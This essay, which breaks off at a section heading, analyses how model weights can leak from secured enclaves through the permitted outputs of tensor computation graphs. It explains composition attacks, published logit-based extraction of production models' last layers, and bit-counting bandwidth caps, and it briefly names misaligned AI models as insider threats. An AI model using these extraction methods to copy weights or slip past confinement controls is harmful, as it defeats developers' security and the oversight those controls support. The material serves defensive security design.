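# How model weights can leak through the permitted outputs of tensor computation graphs

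## What a computation graph is and what it keeps away from the weights

An AI model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them and knows the model's architecture (the layout of the calculation that uses them) can run the model without its developer. Companies that build the most capable models therefore try to confine the weights to a few guarded machines. This is difficult because their own researchers study how a model works largely by running new calculations on its weights. One way to allow this research while protecting the weights is to accept only computation graphs from researchers, instead of ordinary programs. A computation graph is a list of operations on tensors (arrays of numbers) that records which result feeds which operation. A suitably restricted graph cannot open a file or a network connection on the machine that holds the weights,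 but its results still depend on the weights and can leak them.

### Weights and why a state would steal them

The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*. The weights are the product of everything a developer spends on data, algorithms and computing. In a study of weight theft, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs. According to RAND, the thief would still need only the computing power to run the model, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. The stolen copy runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

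Governments have their own reasons to acquire advanced models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protection against states, takes as its main case a laboratory close to automating AI research. A model that can do such research could speed up the development of its successors, so a rival government has a strong incentive to acquire it, or at least to stop others from having it. The standard assumes an adversary comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, also points to the growing dependence of defence, software development and cybersecurity on AI systems.

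RAND grades defences by the strongest attacker they would probably stop, on a scale from Security Level 1 (SL1) to SL5. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 covers the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, and SL5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In 2024 RAND judged that no organisation could yet reach SL5.

### The weight enclave and the software inside it

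Encryption protects weights in storage, but a chip has to hold them in readable form while it computes with them. A weight enclave is the isolated set of machines where this is allowed. In the design of Thiergart and colleagues, each enclave occupies a single facility and belongs to a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Training, inference (running the finished model), fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (studying how a network's internal calculations produce its behaviour) all take place inside the enclave because they need the weights. Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run there. Thiergart and colleagues also prohibit interactive coding in the enclave. Experiments that AI models write and execute run on confined machines elsewhere in the network.

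These rules fit badly with how most researchers work. An interpretability researcher typically runs a few lines of Python, looks at the result and decides what to run next. Under a strict signing rule, each of those steps would need its own review. Popular debugging and interpretability tools are also a problem because, as RAND observed, they give users full access to the weights and so fail RAND's interface requirements for SL3.

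Ordinary research code puts the weights at risk even when the researcher is honest. A system's trusted code base is all the software that must be free of exploitable faults for the protection to hold. For a Python script running next to the weights, it includes the Python interpreter, every package the script imports, a framework such as PyTorch, the numerical libraries under the framework, the graphics processor (GPU) driver and the operating system. According to Nevo, leading AI laboratories can have codebases of up to billions of lines. Nobody can inspect that much code thoroughly enough to protect against a state adversary.

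Faults in widely used software can also stay hidden for a long time. RAND cites Log4Shell, a flaw that sat in a common Java logging library for close to a decade before anyone disclosed it. Some faults are deliberate. In 2018 an attacker added malicious code to a dependency of a popular JavaScript package, and it went undiscovered for nearly two months and 8 million downloads. A dishonest researcher doesn't need a fault, because a script with permission to read the weights and open a network connection can send them out.

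RAND's answer at SL3 is to shrink the software that touches the weights, so that it provides only simple forms of access and uses as little outside code as possible. It lists three acceptable kinds of interface:

- functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as hard to abuse;
- arbitrary code on a machine with a tight limit on its total output;
- an isolated room that no storage device may enter or leave.

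A graph interface falls between reviewed functions and arbitrary code, because the researcher can compose new calculations but only from reviewed parts. It also resembles a device that RAND wants for SL5, modelled on the hardware security module and with an interface specialised for machine learning. Banks and certificate authorities keep cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, which apply a key on request without releasing it.

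### A graph with four operations

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a computation graph as a graph with two kinds of node. Variable nodes stand for values, and apply nodes stand for operations on those values. Each arrow runs from a variable node to an apply node or the reverse, and the arrows never form a loop. A graph of this kind can represent any calculation that a neural network performs on an input.

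OpenXLA's *StableHLO Specification* contains a small example. StableHLO is a language of tensor operations that sits between machine-learning frameworks, such as PyTorch and JAX, and the compilers that turn their programs into machine code. The example is a one-layer network that takes an image of 28 by 28 pixels and returns ten numbers. Four operations do the work:

| Operation | What it takes | What it returns |
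|---|---|---|
| reshape | the image, 28 × 28 | the same pixels as one row of 784 numbers |
| dot (matrix product) | the row of 784; the weights, 784 × 10 | a row of 10 numbers |
| add | the row of 10; the bias, 1 × 10 | a row of 10 numbers |
| maximum | the row of 10; a row of ten zeros | the row with every negative number replaced by zero |

One more line supplies the zeros and another names the output. With *x* for the flattened image, *W* for the weights and *b* for the bias (a second set of learned numbers), the whole graph computes

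*y* = max(*xW* + *b*, 0).

The network has 784 × 10 + 10 = 7,850 learned numbers, and the graph contains none of them. *W* and *b* appear in it only as named inputs with a shape and a number format. Someone who has never seen the weights can therefore write the graph, and someone else can check it, before either array is supplied. Graphs of large language models have many more operations, but they separate the description of the calculation from the numbers in the same way.

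### How a request travels

A research request built on this separation passes through six steps.

1. The researcher writes ordinary Python on a machine outside the enclave, using stand-ins for the weights that have the right shapes but no values.
2. A tracing tool follows the Python code and records the tensor operations in it. The result is a graph in a file, and the Python stays behind.
3. Trusted software at the enclave reads the file, compares every operation with a list of permitted ones and checks that the shapes agree.
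4. A compiler turns the graph into machine code for the AI chips.
5. The runtime, which is the software that manages execution, binds the real weights to the named inputs and runs the calculation.
6. The enclave returns the outputs that the graph declared and discards everything else.

The check in step 3 is fairly mechanical if the graph language is strict. OpenXLA describes StableHLO as a closed set of operations and attaches numbered constraints to each. For a matrix product, the dimensions over which the two arrays combine must have equal sizes, and the input shapes determine the shape of the result. Every line of a StableHLO program also records the types of its inputs and outputs, even though the inputs nearly always determine the output types, so the enclave can compare the declared output type with the one it calculates. If a submitted graph declares that the matrix product in the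 example returns 784 × 10 numbers, the checker can calculate that the result should be 1 × 10 and refuse the request.

A cautious operator would apply stricter rules than the StableHLO specification does. StableHLO permits arrays with unknown dimensions, and if a graph uses them for its outputs, the operator cannot tell in advance how much data it will return, so the operator would accept only fixed output sizes. OpenXLA also acknowledges that existing StableHLO programs sometimes carry attributes that the specification does not describe, and the operator would refuse or strip these.

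The main gain from this arrangement is a smaller trusted code base. The researcher's Python, its imported packages and the tracing tool can all be faulty or malicious, and the worst they can produce is a bad graph. The trusted code consists of the parser, checker, compiler, runtime, drivers and chip firmware. This is still a lot of software, and compilers are especially large, but it stays the same from one experiment to the next, so a security team can examine it once and then only when it changes.

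This approach does not fully fit the draft SL5 standard. Thiergart and colleagues require a signature on all code that runs on the enclave's AI chips, including the binaries of individual operations. A newly compiled graph is new code, so an operator would have to sign it automatically after the check or run the graph as a sequence of operations compiled and signed beforehand. The standard also calls for protection against combinations of permitted operations that leak data.

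### What a pure graph rules out, and when

A pure graph is a computation graph whose only effect is to turn its inputs and the weights into declared outputs. Its author cannot use it to:

- read or write a file;
- open a network socket;
- start another process;
- load a library or fetch further code.

A pure computation graph cannot request a file from the operating system, because its language has no operation for doing so. A program in a sandbox, a confined environment for untrusted programs, can still make that request, and the protection depends on a check that blocks it. StableHLO partly shares the pure graph's form of protection. It has no jump instruction, and its functions are fixed in the program text, so a program cannot compute or assemble them while it runs.

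All of this holds only if every permitted operation is pure, and common graph formats include operations that are not. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, encodes its models as graphs, and its maintainers warn in their security policy that using an untrusted graph is equivalent to running untrusted code. According to an older version of the policy, a running graph may read and write files, send and receive data over the network and start additional processes, all with the permissions of the TensorFlow process. *My model is malware to you* (2025), a conference paper, systematically analyzes TensorFlow functions whose hidden capabilities allow a shared model to act as malware. An enclave that accepted TensorFlow graphs without filtering their operations would therefore be little more secure than one that accepted Python code.

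StableHLO is much closer to pure arithmetic, but its custom_call operation can also run code outside the graph. The operation calls a function by name, and what that function does depends entirely on the software installed on the machine. It could be a faster matrix product or a host callback, which passes an array from the AI chip to ordinary code on the host computer and waits for a result. The operation has a flag for side effects, but whoever writes the graph sets the flag, so a checker can't rely on it to detect a hostile graph. The remedy is to refuse all custom calls or allow only a short list of named functions that the security team has reviewed.

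Purity also depends on the software that processes the graph. A fault in the compiler, or in the code for a single operation, could let a well-chosen graph write outside its own memory and take control of the machine, even if the graph uses only permitted operations. Public projects offer limited assurance against such faults. TensorFlow's maintainers say that compiling models through the recommended entry points of JAX and of XLA, the compiler that TensorFlow and JAX share, "should be safe", but they advise caution with several of the compiler's test and debugging utilities, whose designers did not have untrusted data in mind. They recognise memory corruption in a TensorFlow operation as a security issue only if an attacker can reach and exploit it through a benign production model, which excludes faults that only a hostile graph can trigger. An enclave's operator has to expect hostile graphs,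 and would need to test such software against them independently.

Finally, the researcher must receive only the declared outputs. Error messages, logs and performance profiles can also depend on the values in a calculation, so any that the researcher receives count as outputs and need the same controls.

### NNsight and NDIF

Researchers already use a similar interface for a different purpose. NNsight is a Python library for experiments on the internals of neural networks, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared service that runs those experiments on large models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built them because few academic groups can afford to host such models. They surveyed interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that score under 40% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although much stronger models were available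 for download.

In the system they described, the researcher writes PyTorch code inside a marked block. NNsight records the code instead of executing it immediately. The recording is an intervention graph, a small computation graph connected to the model's own. Connections called getters bring values from the model's calculation into the researcher's, and setters put values back. A setter may not feed a part of the model that its own getters depend on, because that would create a loop. During recording, PyTorch can check shapes and number formats using arrays without contents, so the researcher can find many mistakes before sending anything. NNsight then sends the graph to NDIF, which inserts it into the calculation of a model already in its memory.

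Their demonstration runs Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on the prompt "The truth is the". The researcher's code sets three activations (intermediate values in the model's calculation) in one layer to 10, and the model continues with "lie". The researcher gets back only the values they mark with the command .save(). In this case, they save the model's output, including the logits (the scores the model gives to every possible next token). The researcher's own computer then picks the token with the highest score. The saved values correspond to the declared outputs in an enclave.

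However, NDIF serves models with open weights, which anyone can download, and was never meant to keep weights secret. Returning only the marked values saves communication. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wanted users to be able to express every experiment they could run in PyTorch on their own hardware, including changes to the weights and whole training loops. This freedom would be a serious weakness if the weights were secret.

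NNsight has also moved away from graphs. By April 2026, its developers had described how the library extracts the source code of the marked block, compiles it and runs it in a separate thread. The Python package index, PyPI, listed release 0.8.4 that June. The developers' guide also covers remote execution on NDIF, which suggests that a remote request now contains code instead of a list of tensor operations. This change doesn't weaken secrecy for open models, because their weights are already public. An operator with secret weights would have to bring Python back into the trusted code base to adopt it, so the graph-based design in the original paper is still the better one to follow for an enclave.

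### The threat model

If a laboratory accepts only pure graphs and has met the conditions above, the adversary can only write graphs and read their declared outputs. The adversary knows the architecture, because writing graphs for the model requires it, and can use earlier results to design each new graph.

Such a person may not look like a spy. RAND notes that intelligence services often hide their identity and aims from the employees they recruit, and that some train candidates before a company hires them. An outsider with a researcher's stolen credentials would have the same powers, as would an AI model that writes experiments for the laboratory. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models as a distinct form of insider threat.

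We assume that the checker, compiler, runtime and hardware work as intended, so no graph can exploit a fault in them. We also leave out what an observer could learn from a calculation's timing or from a chip's power use or emitted signals. These side channels are real, and TensorFlow's maintainers cite published research on leaks between processes that share a GPU. They need different remedies, and those RAND lists for SL5 include constant inference times and deliberate noise.

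## Why a pure graph can still return the weights

A pure graph cannot send the weights anywhere by itself, but it computes with them and returns the result to its author. The author can choose a calculation whose result contains the weights, or enough information to work them out later. Purity does not prevent this, because the graph uses only operations that its language allows. Computer scientists have known since the early 1970s that controlling access to data and controlling leaks are separate problems.

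### The confinement problem

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The customer can limit the program to reading the data it needs, but the program may then pass that data to the program's owner. Lampson called the task of constraining a program so that it can transmit information only to its caller the "confinement problem".

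One of Lampson's examples is the bill for the program's services. The owner must receive a copy, so a dishonest program could encode some of the customer's data in the amount charged. A strict format for bills would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but Lampson noted that eliminating it takes much more far-reaching measures. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel, as opposed to storage channels such as files and covert channels such as the program's effect on the system's load. In the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov describes legitimate channels as "declared outputs", also the term for what a computation graph returns.

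A pure graph has no storage channels, and the threat model above excludes covert channels, so the weights can leak only through the declared outputs. These can carry much more information than the bill in Lampson's example, because the graph's author receives the entire result, whereas the owner of Lampson's program received only an amount of money.

Lampson's remedy for legitimate channels was to let the customer determine what goes into them, for example by calculating the bill from a published price list. For a research request, the laboratory would have to settle the result before the graph runs, which would leave no experiment to do. Lampson also required a confined program to keep nothing in memory between calls. A pure graph satisfies this rule, but its author can save every result and combine them afterwards. For covert channels, Lampson mentioned the less demanding option of accepting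 some leakage and capping it. A bandwidth limit applies the same idea to declared outputs.

The restrictions on pure graphs concern code execution, meaning what a program may do to the machine it runs on. Confinement concerns information flow, and information flows from the weights to an output if changing the weights can change that output. A program can be safe in one respect and unsafe in the other. For example, a graph that names a weight matrix as its output performs no operations and can't damage the machine, but it still returns the matrix.

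### The argument in four steps

The case against relying on purity alone is short:

1. The graph has to read the weights.
2. A useful result varies with the weights.
3. Whoever writes the graph chooses how the result varies with them.
4. The writer can therefore choose results that reveal the weights.

It is hard to escape the argument by denying that the graph reads the weights. A calculation that doesn't need them doesn't need the enclave either, and the researcher could run it on any other computer. Much the same goes for results that do not vary with the weights. A researcher could obtain such a result by filling the arrays with random numbers of the right shape. (Security researchers call this independence from the secret noninterference, and it is too strict a requirement for any useful graph.)

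In a language with general tensor arithmetic, a graph's author can specify almost any function of the weights that fits in the available time and memory. To limit this, an operator could permit fewer operations, or fix the whole calculation and let researchers choose only its inputs. Either rule narrows what a thief can compute, but the outputs still depend on the weights.

A pure graph can return the weights, but how long a theft would take depends on how many bits each result can hold and how many results the graph is allowed to return.

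### A matrix with four weights

Suppose that the secret is a single matrix with two rows and two columns:

*W* = [[2, −1], [0, 3]]

The first row of *W* contains 2 and −1, and the second contains 0 and 3. An author who knows the shape of *W* but none of its entries can obtain them in at least three ways.

| Requested outputs | Results | What each result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | [[2, −1], [0, 3]] | the whole matrix |
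| *W* times (1, 0); *W* times (0, 1) | (2, 0); (−1, 3) | one column |
| *u*ᵀ*Wv* for four pairs of *u* and *v* | 2; −1; 0; 3 | one entry |

The expression *u*ᵀ*Wv* multiplies *W* by the vector *v*, then multiplies the two resulting numbers by the matching entries of *u* and adds them. With *v* = (0, 1), the product *Wv* is (−1, 3), and *u* = (1, 0) keeps the first number, −1. The other three ways of choosing *u* and *v* from (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the remaining entries of *W*.

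Forbidding graphs from naming a weight matrix as an output blocks only the first of these requests. If the operator limits each request to a single number, the author must make four requests instead of one but still gets the same four numbers. To recover an *n* × *n* matrix, the author needs *n* vectors or *n*² single numbers. If *n* is 4,096, that means 4,096 vectors or about 16.8 million numbers.

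Any two vectors will recover *W* as long as neither is a multiple of the other, so they don't need a telltale pattern of ones and zeros. For example, multiplying *W* by (1, 1) gives (1, 3), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (3, −3). Half the sum of these results is (2, 0), the first column of *W*, and half the difference is (−1, 3), the second. Larger matrices require more vectors, but ordinary research data can supply them, so a checker cannot rely on the inputs looking suspicious.

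### Forbidding the operations that expose weights

The operator can't simply forbid the operations that expose weights, because the model needs them too. The toy example uses matrix multiplication and selection, and a language model consists largely of these. To process a token, the model first selects that token's row from a table of weights. In many models this row, unaltered, is the first activation. A researcher who is allowed to save that activation for any token can copy the table by doing so for every token in the vocabulary, using only operations that the model itself uses.

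Attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different tokens, includes almost the same computation as the third request in the table. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the score between two tokens as *x*ᵀ*Wy*, where *x* and *y* are the tokens' vectors and *W* is a matrix of learned weights. An operator who forbids this product would therefore also forbid attention.

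The operator might instead require weights to pass through a nonlinear step before anything leaves the enclave. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that this is not enough to protect the weights of a single attention head. A head converts its scores into shares that add up to one, then uses those shares to average values computed from the tokens. With only two tokens, the conversion is an S-shaped function that an observer can invert, so each output gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. For vectors of length *d*, about *d*² outputs determine all the weights. The proof assumes exact outputs and an observer who can choose any input vectors, but a second result allows for small errors in the outputs under some conditions on the weights.

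Real models add up the contributions of many heads. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that different weights in such models can produce identical outputs, so no number of queries can tell them apart. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) proves that once the heads that no observer could distinguish are merged, exact outputs determine the rest. For *H* merged heads, this takes 4*Hd*² − 2*H* + 1 outputs, or about four for each unknown number. The result also extends to a one-layer Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) under additional conditions.

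Neither paper recovers a full language model, but someone writing a graph can run a single layer of a large model on its own and give it whatever input vectors the proofs require.

A list of permitted operations cannot stop a composition attack, in which an attacker steals the weights by combining steps that are each allowed. An attacker can also encode weight data inside results that look ordinary.

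### Allowing only the developer's forward pass

A stricter operator could refuse all graphs except the developer's own forward pass, the fixed calculation that turns input tokens into logits. Researchers would then choose the text and receive the logits. Customers of commercial models have had similar access through application programming interfaces (APIs), and attacks on these services show which leaks this rule would still allow.

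The forward pass usually ends with a matrix product. The earlier layers turn the text into a vector *h*, called the hidden state, and the last layer multiplies it by a weight matrix *M* to give the logits, *z* = *Mh*. In a large model, *h* has thousands of entries and *z* has tens of thousands or more, one for each token in the vocabulary. Computing the logits from a much shorter vector leaves a pattern in them.

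Take a hidden state with two numbers and a vocabulary of four tokens, and let the rows of *M* be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might give the following values:

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Logits (returned) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 5) |

The logits for C equal those for B minus those for A, and the logits for every prompt are a combination of those for A and B. The third logit is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is always twice the first minus the second. These relations come from *M*, and an observer can find them without seeing any hidden states.

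Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) prove in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that, in general, the logits lie in a subspace, a flat region of the space of all possible logits, whose dimension is at most the length of the hidden state. An observer who collects enough outputs can learn that length by counting how many are independent. In practice, rounding makes the count slightly inexact. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested the method on six open models and came within one of the true value for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they obtained 757 instead of 768, and they found that this was because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

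The same outputs nearly reveal the last layer itself. Put the logits for A and B side by side as the columns of a matrix *Q*. Then *Q* = *MH*, where the columns of *H* are the two hidden states. The observer has *Q* but cannot separate *M* from *H*. For any invertible matrix *G* (one whose effect another matrix can undo), a model with last layer *MG* and hidden states *G*⁻¹*h* would return exactly the same logits, because

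(*MG*)(*G*⁻¹*h*) = *Mh*.

For instance, doubling the first column of *M* and halving the first number of every hidden state leaves the logits unchanged. The observer can therefore recover the last layer from the logits only up to multiplication by an invertible matrix.

This leaves only part of the layer uncertain. In the example, *M* has eight numbers and *G* has four, so the observer learns four numbers, the coefficients 1 and 1 in the rule for the third logit and 2 and −1 in the rule for the fourth. One of the Llama models that Carlini and colleagues cite has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Its last layer contains about 131 million weights and the unknown matrix about 17 million, so the logits determine roughly 87% of the layer's degrees of freedom.

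If the researcher also receives the hidden states, no uncertainty remains. In the example, *H* is then known, and *M* = *QH*⁻¹ recovers all eight entries. The same calculation works for any matrix inside the model if the researcher can read its inputs and outputs precisely enough and for enough independent inputs. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) studies how to identify stacks of several attention layers from one set of inputs fixed in advance when the hidden values are visible. Interpretability researchers routinely ask for hidden values, but a rule that permits only the forward pass protects most of the weights only if it also withholds those values.

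### Parameters, function and imitation

A thief who copies a model's function can reproduce its output for every input without having the same parameters. For example, a network with one neuron that computes 3 × max(2*x*, 0) and another that computes 2 × max(3*x*, 0) both return 6*x* for positive *x* and zero otherwise, so no query can distinguish them. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) describes this freedom to rescale weights and also explains that neurons in the same layer can swap places without changing the output.

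For most thieves, an exact copy of the function is as good as the original parameters, because it runs in the same way and is just as capable. Recovering a layer only "up to an invertible matrix" is therefore little obstacle to a thief who can recover the other layers in matching form. The last layer alone is not enough to run a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it.

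An imitation is a separate model trained on the outputs of the original. This training is usually called distillation, and in it a student model learns from a teacher's answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) notes that distillation avoids much of the computation needed to train from scratch, and that token probabilities and reasoning traces are among the outputs that put a provider's capabilities at risk. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) call the result a substitute model and use "fidelity" for how closely it matches its target. Fidelity can be high on tasks the training examples covered and low elsewhere. Biswas and colleagues point out that even a very close match on a test set does not show that anyone has recovered the parameters.

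Confining the weights does little to prevent imitation. Any customer who can prompt a model can train another model on its replies, and according to *DistillGuard* (2026), the provider cannot tell these queries from legitimate ones. An enclave is meant to prevent theft of the parameters or an exact equivalent. But a researcher who receives logits and activations also has more information for imitating the model than a customer who receives only text.

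### Two extraction attacks, 2020 and 2024

The first of two landmark attacks recovered entire networks, but only very small ones. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treated the weights like the key of a cipher. Cryptographers expect a good cipher to keep its key secret even from an attacker who can choose messages and see the encrypted results. Nobody designs neural networks to meet that standard, so the researchers expected them to fail it.

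The method applies to networks built from ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero, as the maximum operation does in the StableHLO example. The output of such a network follows a straight line as the input changes, until a neuron switches on or off and the slope changes. The sizes of these slope changes reveal the weights that lead into the neuron. After recovering one layer, the attacker can account for its effect and continue with the next.

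The largest network they extracted had 100,480 parameters and recognised handwritten digits. Extracting it took about 3 million queries and less than an hour, and no recovered weight was off by more than about 1.4 billionths. The attacker needed to know the architecture and be able to choose any input and read the complete output, which the network calculated with 64-bit numbers.

The 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of much larger models that OpenAI sold access to. OpenAI's API returned the logarithms of the five highest token probabilities rather than full logits, and it let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The team combined many responses to reconstruct complete sets of logits, up to a constant that does not matter here, and then applied the linear algebra described above.

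| OpenAI model | Length of hidden state | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the experiment, and it confirmed that all five lengths were correct. The team extracted the last layer only for ada and babbage, with a typical error below 0.0007 after accounting for the unknown invertible matrix. They then deleted the data. Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness and estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden state has about 4,096 numbers, spending less than $1,000 on queries.

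OpenAI and Google responded by changing their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the major models no longer offered the queries the attack used, but that slower methods might still reconstruct the logits. Access to log probabilities has also narrowed. In October 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered them, and only for a handful of models, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025).

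OpenAI's support for log probabilities currently varies by model. *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, acknowledges that support for API parameters in general can vary this way. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's forum, a developer quotes an error message that rules out log probabilities for reasoning models. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer describes getting them from both models with reasoning switched off.

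A commercial service can reasonably withhold outputs such as logits, because most customers want only text. Withholding them would be a much greater loss for an enclave, because people who study models use logits as basic data.

### What extraction from queries has reached since

Work on extracting whole networks has progressed much more in depth than in size. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) found that earlier attacks had in practice stalled at about the third layer. One group had reported success on a network with 1.2 million parameters, but assumed that an earlier stage of the attack had already supplied the absolute values of the weights. Liu and colleagues removed several causes of failure and, using only queries, extracted almost all the weights of eight-layer networks with just eight neurons in each layer.

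Weight recovery can also work with much less informative outputs. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports attacks that use only the name of the winning category, without any scores. They recovered networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons, except for neurons that were almost never active, and the copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of random test inputs. The attacks still needed many queries.

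Biswas and colleagues had less success copying two image classifiers. Their copies agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of images, although their software had access to hidden activations and, at some stages, the true weights. The researchers used this extra access to support a method designed for category labels instead of simply solving for each matrix, so their results don't contradict the ease of solving *M* = *QH*⁻¹.

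The 2024 attack on the last layer is still the landmark result for production language models. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review from November, cites it as its example of exact extraction from such a model. It appears impractical to resolve even about half of the remaining uncertainty about that layer through an API. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the necessary queries would cost more than $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and more than $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. They roughly extrapolate that the calculation for the larger model would then take thousands of years with known methods.

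A rule that allows only the forward pass and returns only logits would protect most of a large model's weights from published attacks. This protection is useful but limited, because the draft SL5 standard assumes an adversary whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art.

The assurance does not carry over to an enclave that accepts general graphs. Carlini and colleagues listed the reasons why the attacks on small ReLU networks fail on production language models:

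- language models accept only tokens as input, so the attacker cannot change an input by a tiny amount;
- they use other functions in place of ReLUs;
- they contain attention, normalisation and other components that the attacks cannot handle;
- they are orders of magnitude larger;
- their APIs return numbers of limited precision.

Several of these obstacles come from the API rather than the model. Someone writing a graph can feed vectors directly into any layer, isolate one matrix and request its output at whatever precision the chips provide. Recovering each matrix is then a larger version of the two-by-two example and requires no cryptanalysis. To keep the obstacles in place, an operator would have to refuse requests that set activations, read them or isolate parts of the model, but interpretability researchers need the enclave for those requests.

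## How many bits can leave, and how a bandwidth limit caps them

An enclave has to release results that depend on the weights, but its operator can limit how much those results reveal. A 100-bit result cannot reveal more than 100 bits about the weights, whatever calculation produced it. The weights of a large model fill about a terabyte, so a cap on outgoing data can make copying them extremely slow. How well this works depends on how much data researchers need to take out and how small a useful copy of the weights can be.

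### Leakage in bits

Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), measures a leak by how much it helps an observer guess the secret. A secret's vulnerability is the chance that an observer who makes the best possible guess gets it right on the first try. A secret with 16 equally likely values has a vulnerability of 1/16. Leakage compares this chance before and after the observer sees an output:

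leakage = log₂ (chance after seeing the output ÷ chance before).

If an output narrows the 16 possibilities to four, the chance of guessing correctly rises from 1/16 to 1/4. That is a fourfold increase, so the leakage is 2 bits. This measure is called min-entropy leakage.

Earlier researchers mostly measured leaks with Shannon entropy, which averages over all outcomes and so can hide a serious risk. Smith demonstrates this with two programs that each take a random 32-bit number as the secret. Program A returns the entire number if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise returns 1. Program B always returns the last five bits. Measured by Shannon entropy, A leaks about 4.2 bits and B leaks 5, so A seems slightly safer. But A reveals the whole secret one time in eight, while someone who sees B's output has only one chance in 134 million of guessing it. Min-entropy leakage, which is 29 bits for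 A and 5 bits for B, is a better measure for weight theft because a thief only has to succeed once.

### Why the output's size sets a ceiling

For each possible output, the observer has one best guess at the secret. With *N* possible outputs, there are at most *N* such guesses, and the observer can succeed only if the secret is one of them. If the most likely secret had probability *V* beforehand, the chance that the secret is among these guesses is at most *N* × *V*. Seeing the output therefore multiplies the observer's chance of guessing correctly by at most *N*, so the leakage is at most log₂ *N* bits.

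A 32-bit output has 2³² possible values and therefore leaks at most 32 bits. This limit doesn't depend on the graph's operations, the observer's computing power or what the observer already knew, so an operator can apply it to a graph that nobody at the laboratory understands.

Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, define leakage for calculations that involve chance, and the same ceiling follows from their definition in one line:

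Σ*ᵧ* max*ₓ* π(*x*)*C*(*x*, *y*) ≤ Σ*ᵧ* max*ₓ* π(*x*) = *N* × *V*.

Here π(*x*) is the chance, before the run, that the secret is *x*, and *C*(*x*, *y*) is the chance that *x* leads to the output *y*. The left side is the observer's chance of success after the run. The inequality holds because *C*(*x*, *y*) is never more than 1.

The operator has to count every possible output, including error messages and results that no legitimate request would produce. If a result can have any length up to a maximum, its length also carries information, which is another reason to fix output sizes in advance.

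The ceilings of repeated runs add up. Two runs with *N*₁ and *N*₂ possible outputs can produce at most *N*₁ × *N*₂ pairs of results, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. This holds even if a researcher designs the second graph after seeing the first result. Each of the *N*₁ first results leads the researcher to some second graph with at most *N*₂ possible results, so there are still at most *N*₁ × *N*₂ pairs. Kawamoto and colleagues' results on combined leaks do not cover this case, because they assume that runs do not influence each other. The counting argument also holds if several people pool their results. An operator can therefore add up bits across runs, days and people to get a valid ceiling on what all of them together have learned.

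The actual leak is often much smaller than the ceiling. For example, a number requested twice counts twice towards the ceiling, even though the second copy reveals nothing new.

### A trillion weights

A trillion weights at 8 bits each take up 8 trillion bits, or 1 TB. If each run returns a single 32-bit score, such as the model's accuracy on a test, a full copy would need at least 250 billion runs. At 10,000 runs a day, that would take 25 million days, or about 68,000 years.

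Outputs are much larger when they include activations. If a researcher saves 10,000 two-byte values for each of a million tokens, the result is 20 GB. Fifty such results are as large as the whole model, and a busy interpretability team could plausibly request that much during ordinary work.

Both figures assume that every bit of output carries a new bit of the weights. A real thief would probably get less than that out of each bit, because the results also have to pass for research data. But the thief may not need all 8 trillion bits.

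### How small a useful copy can be

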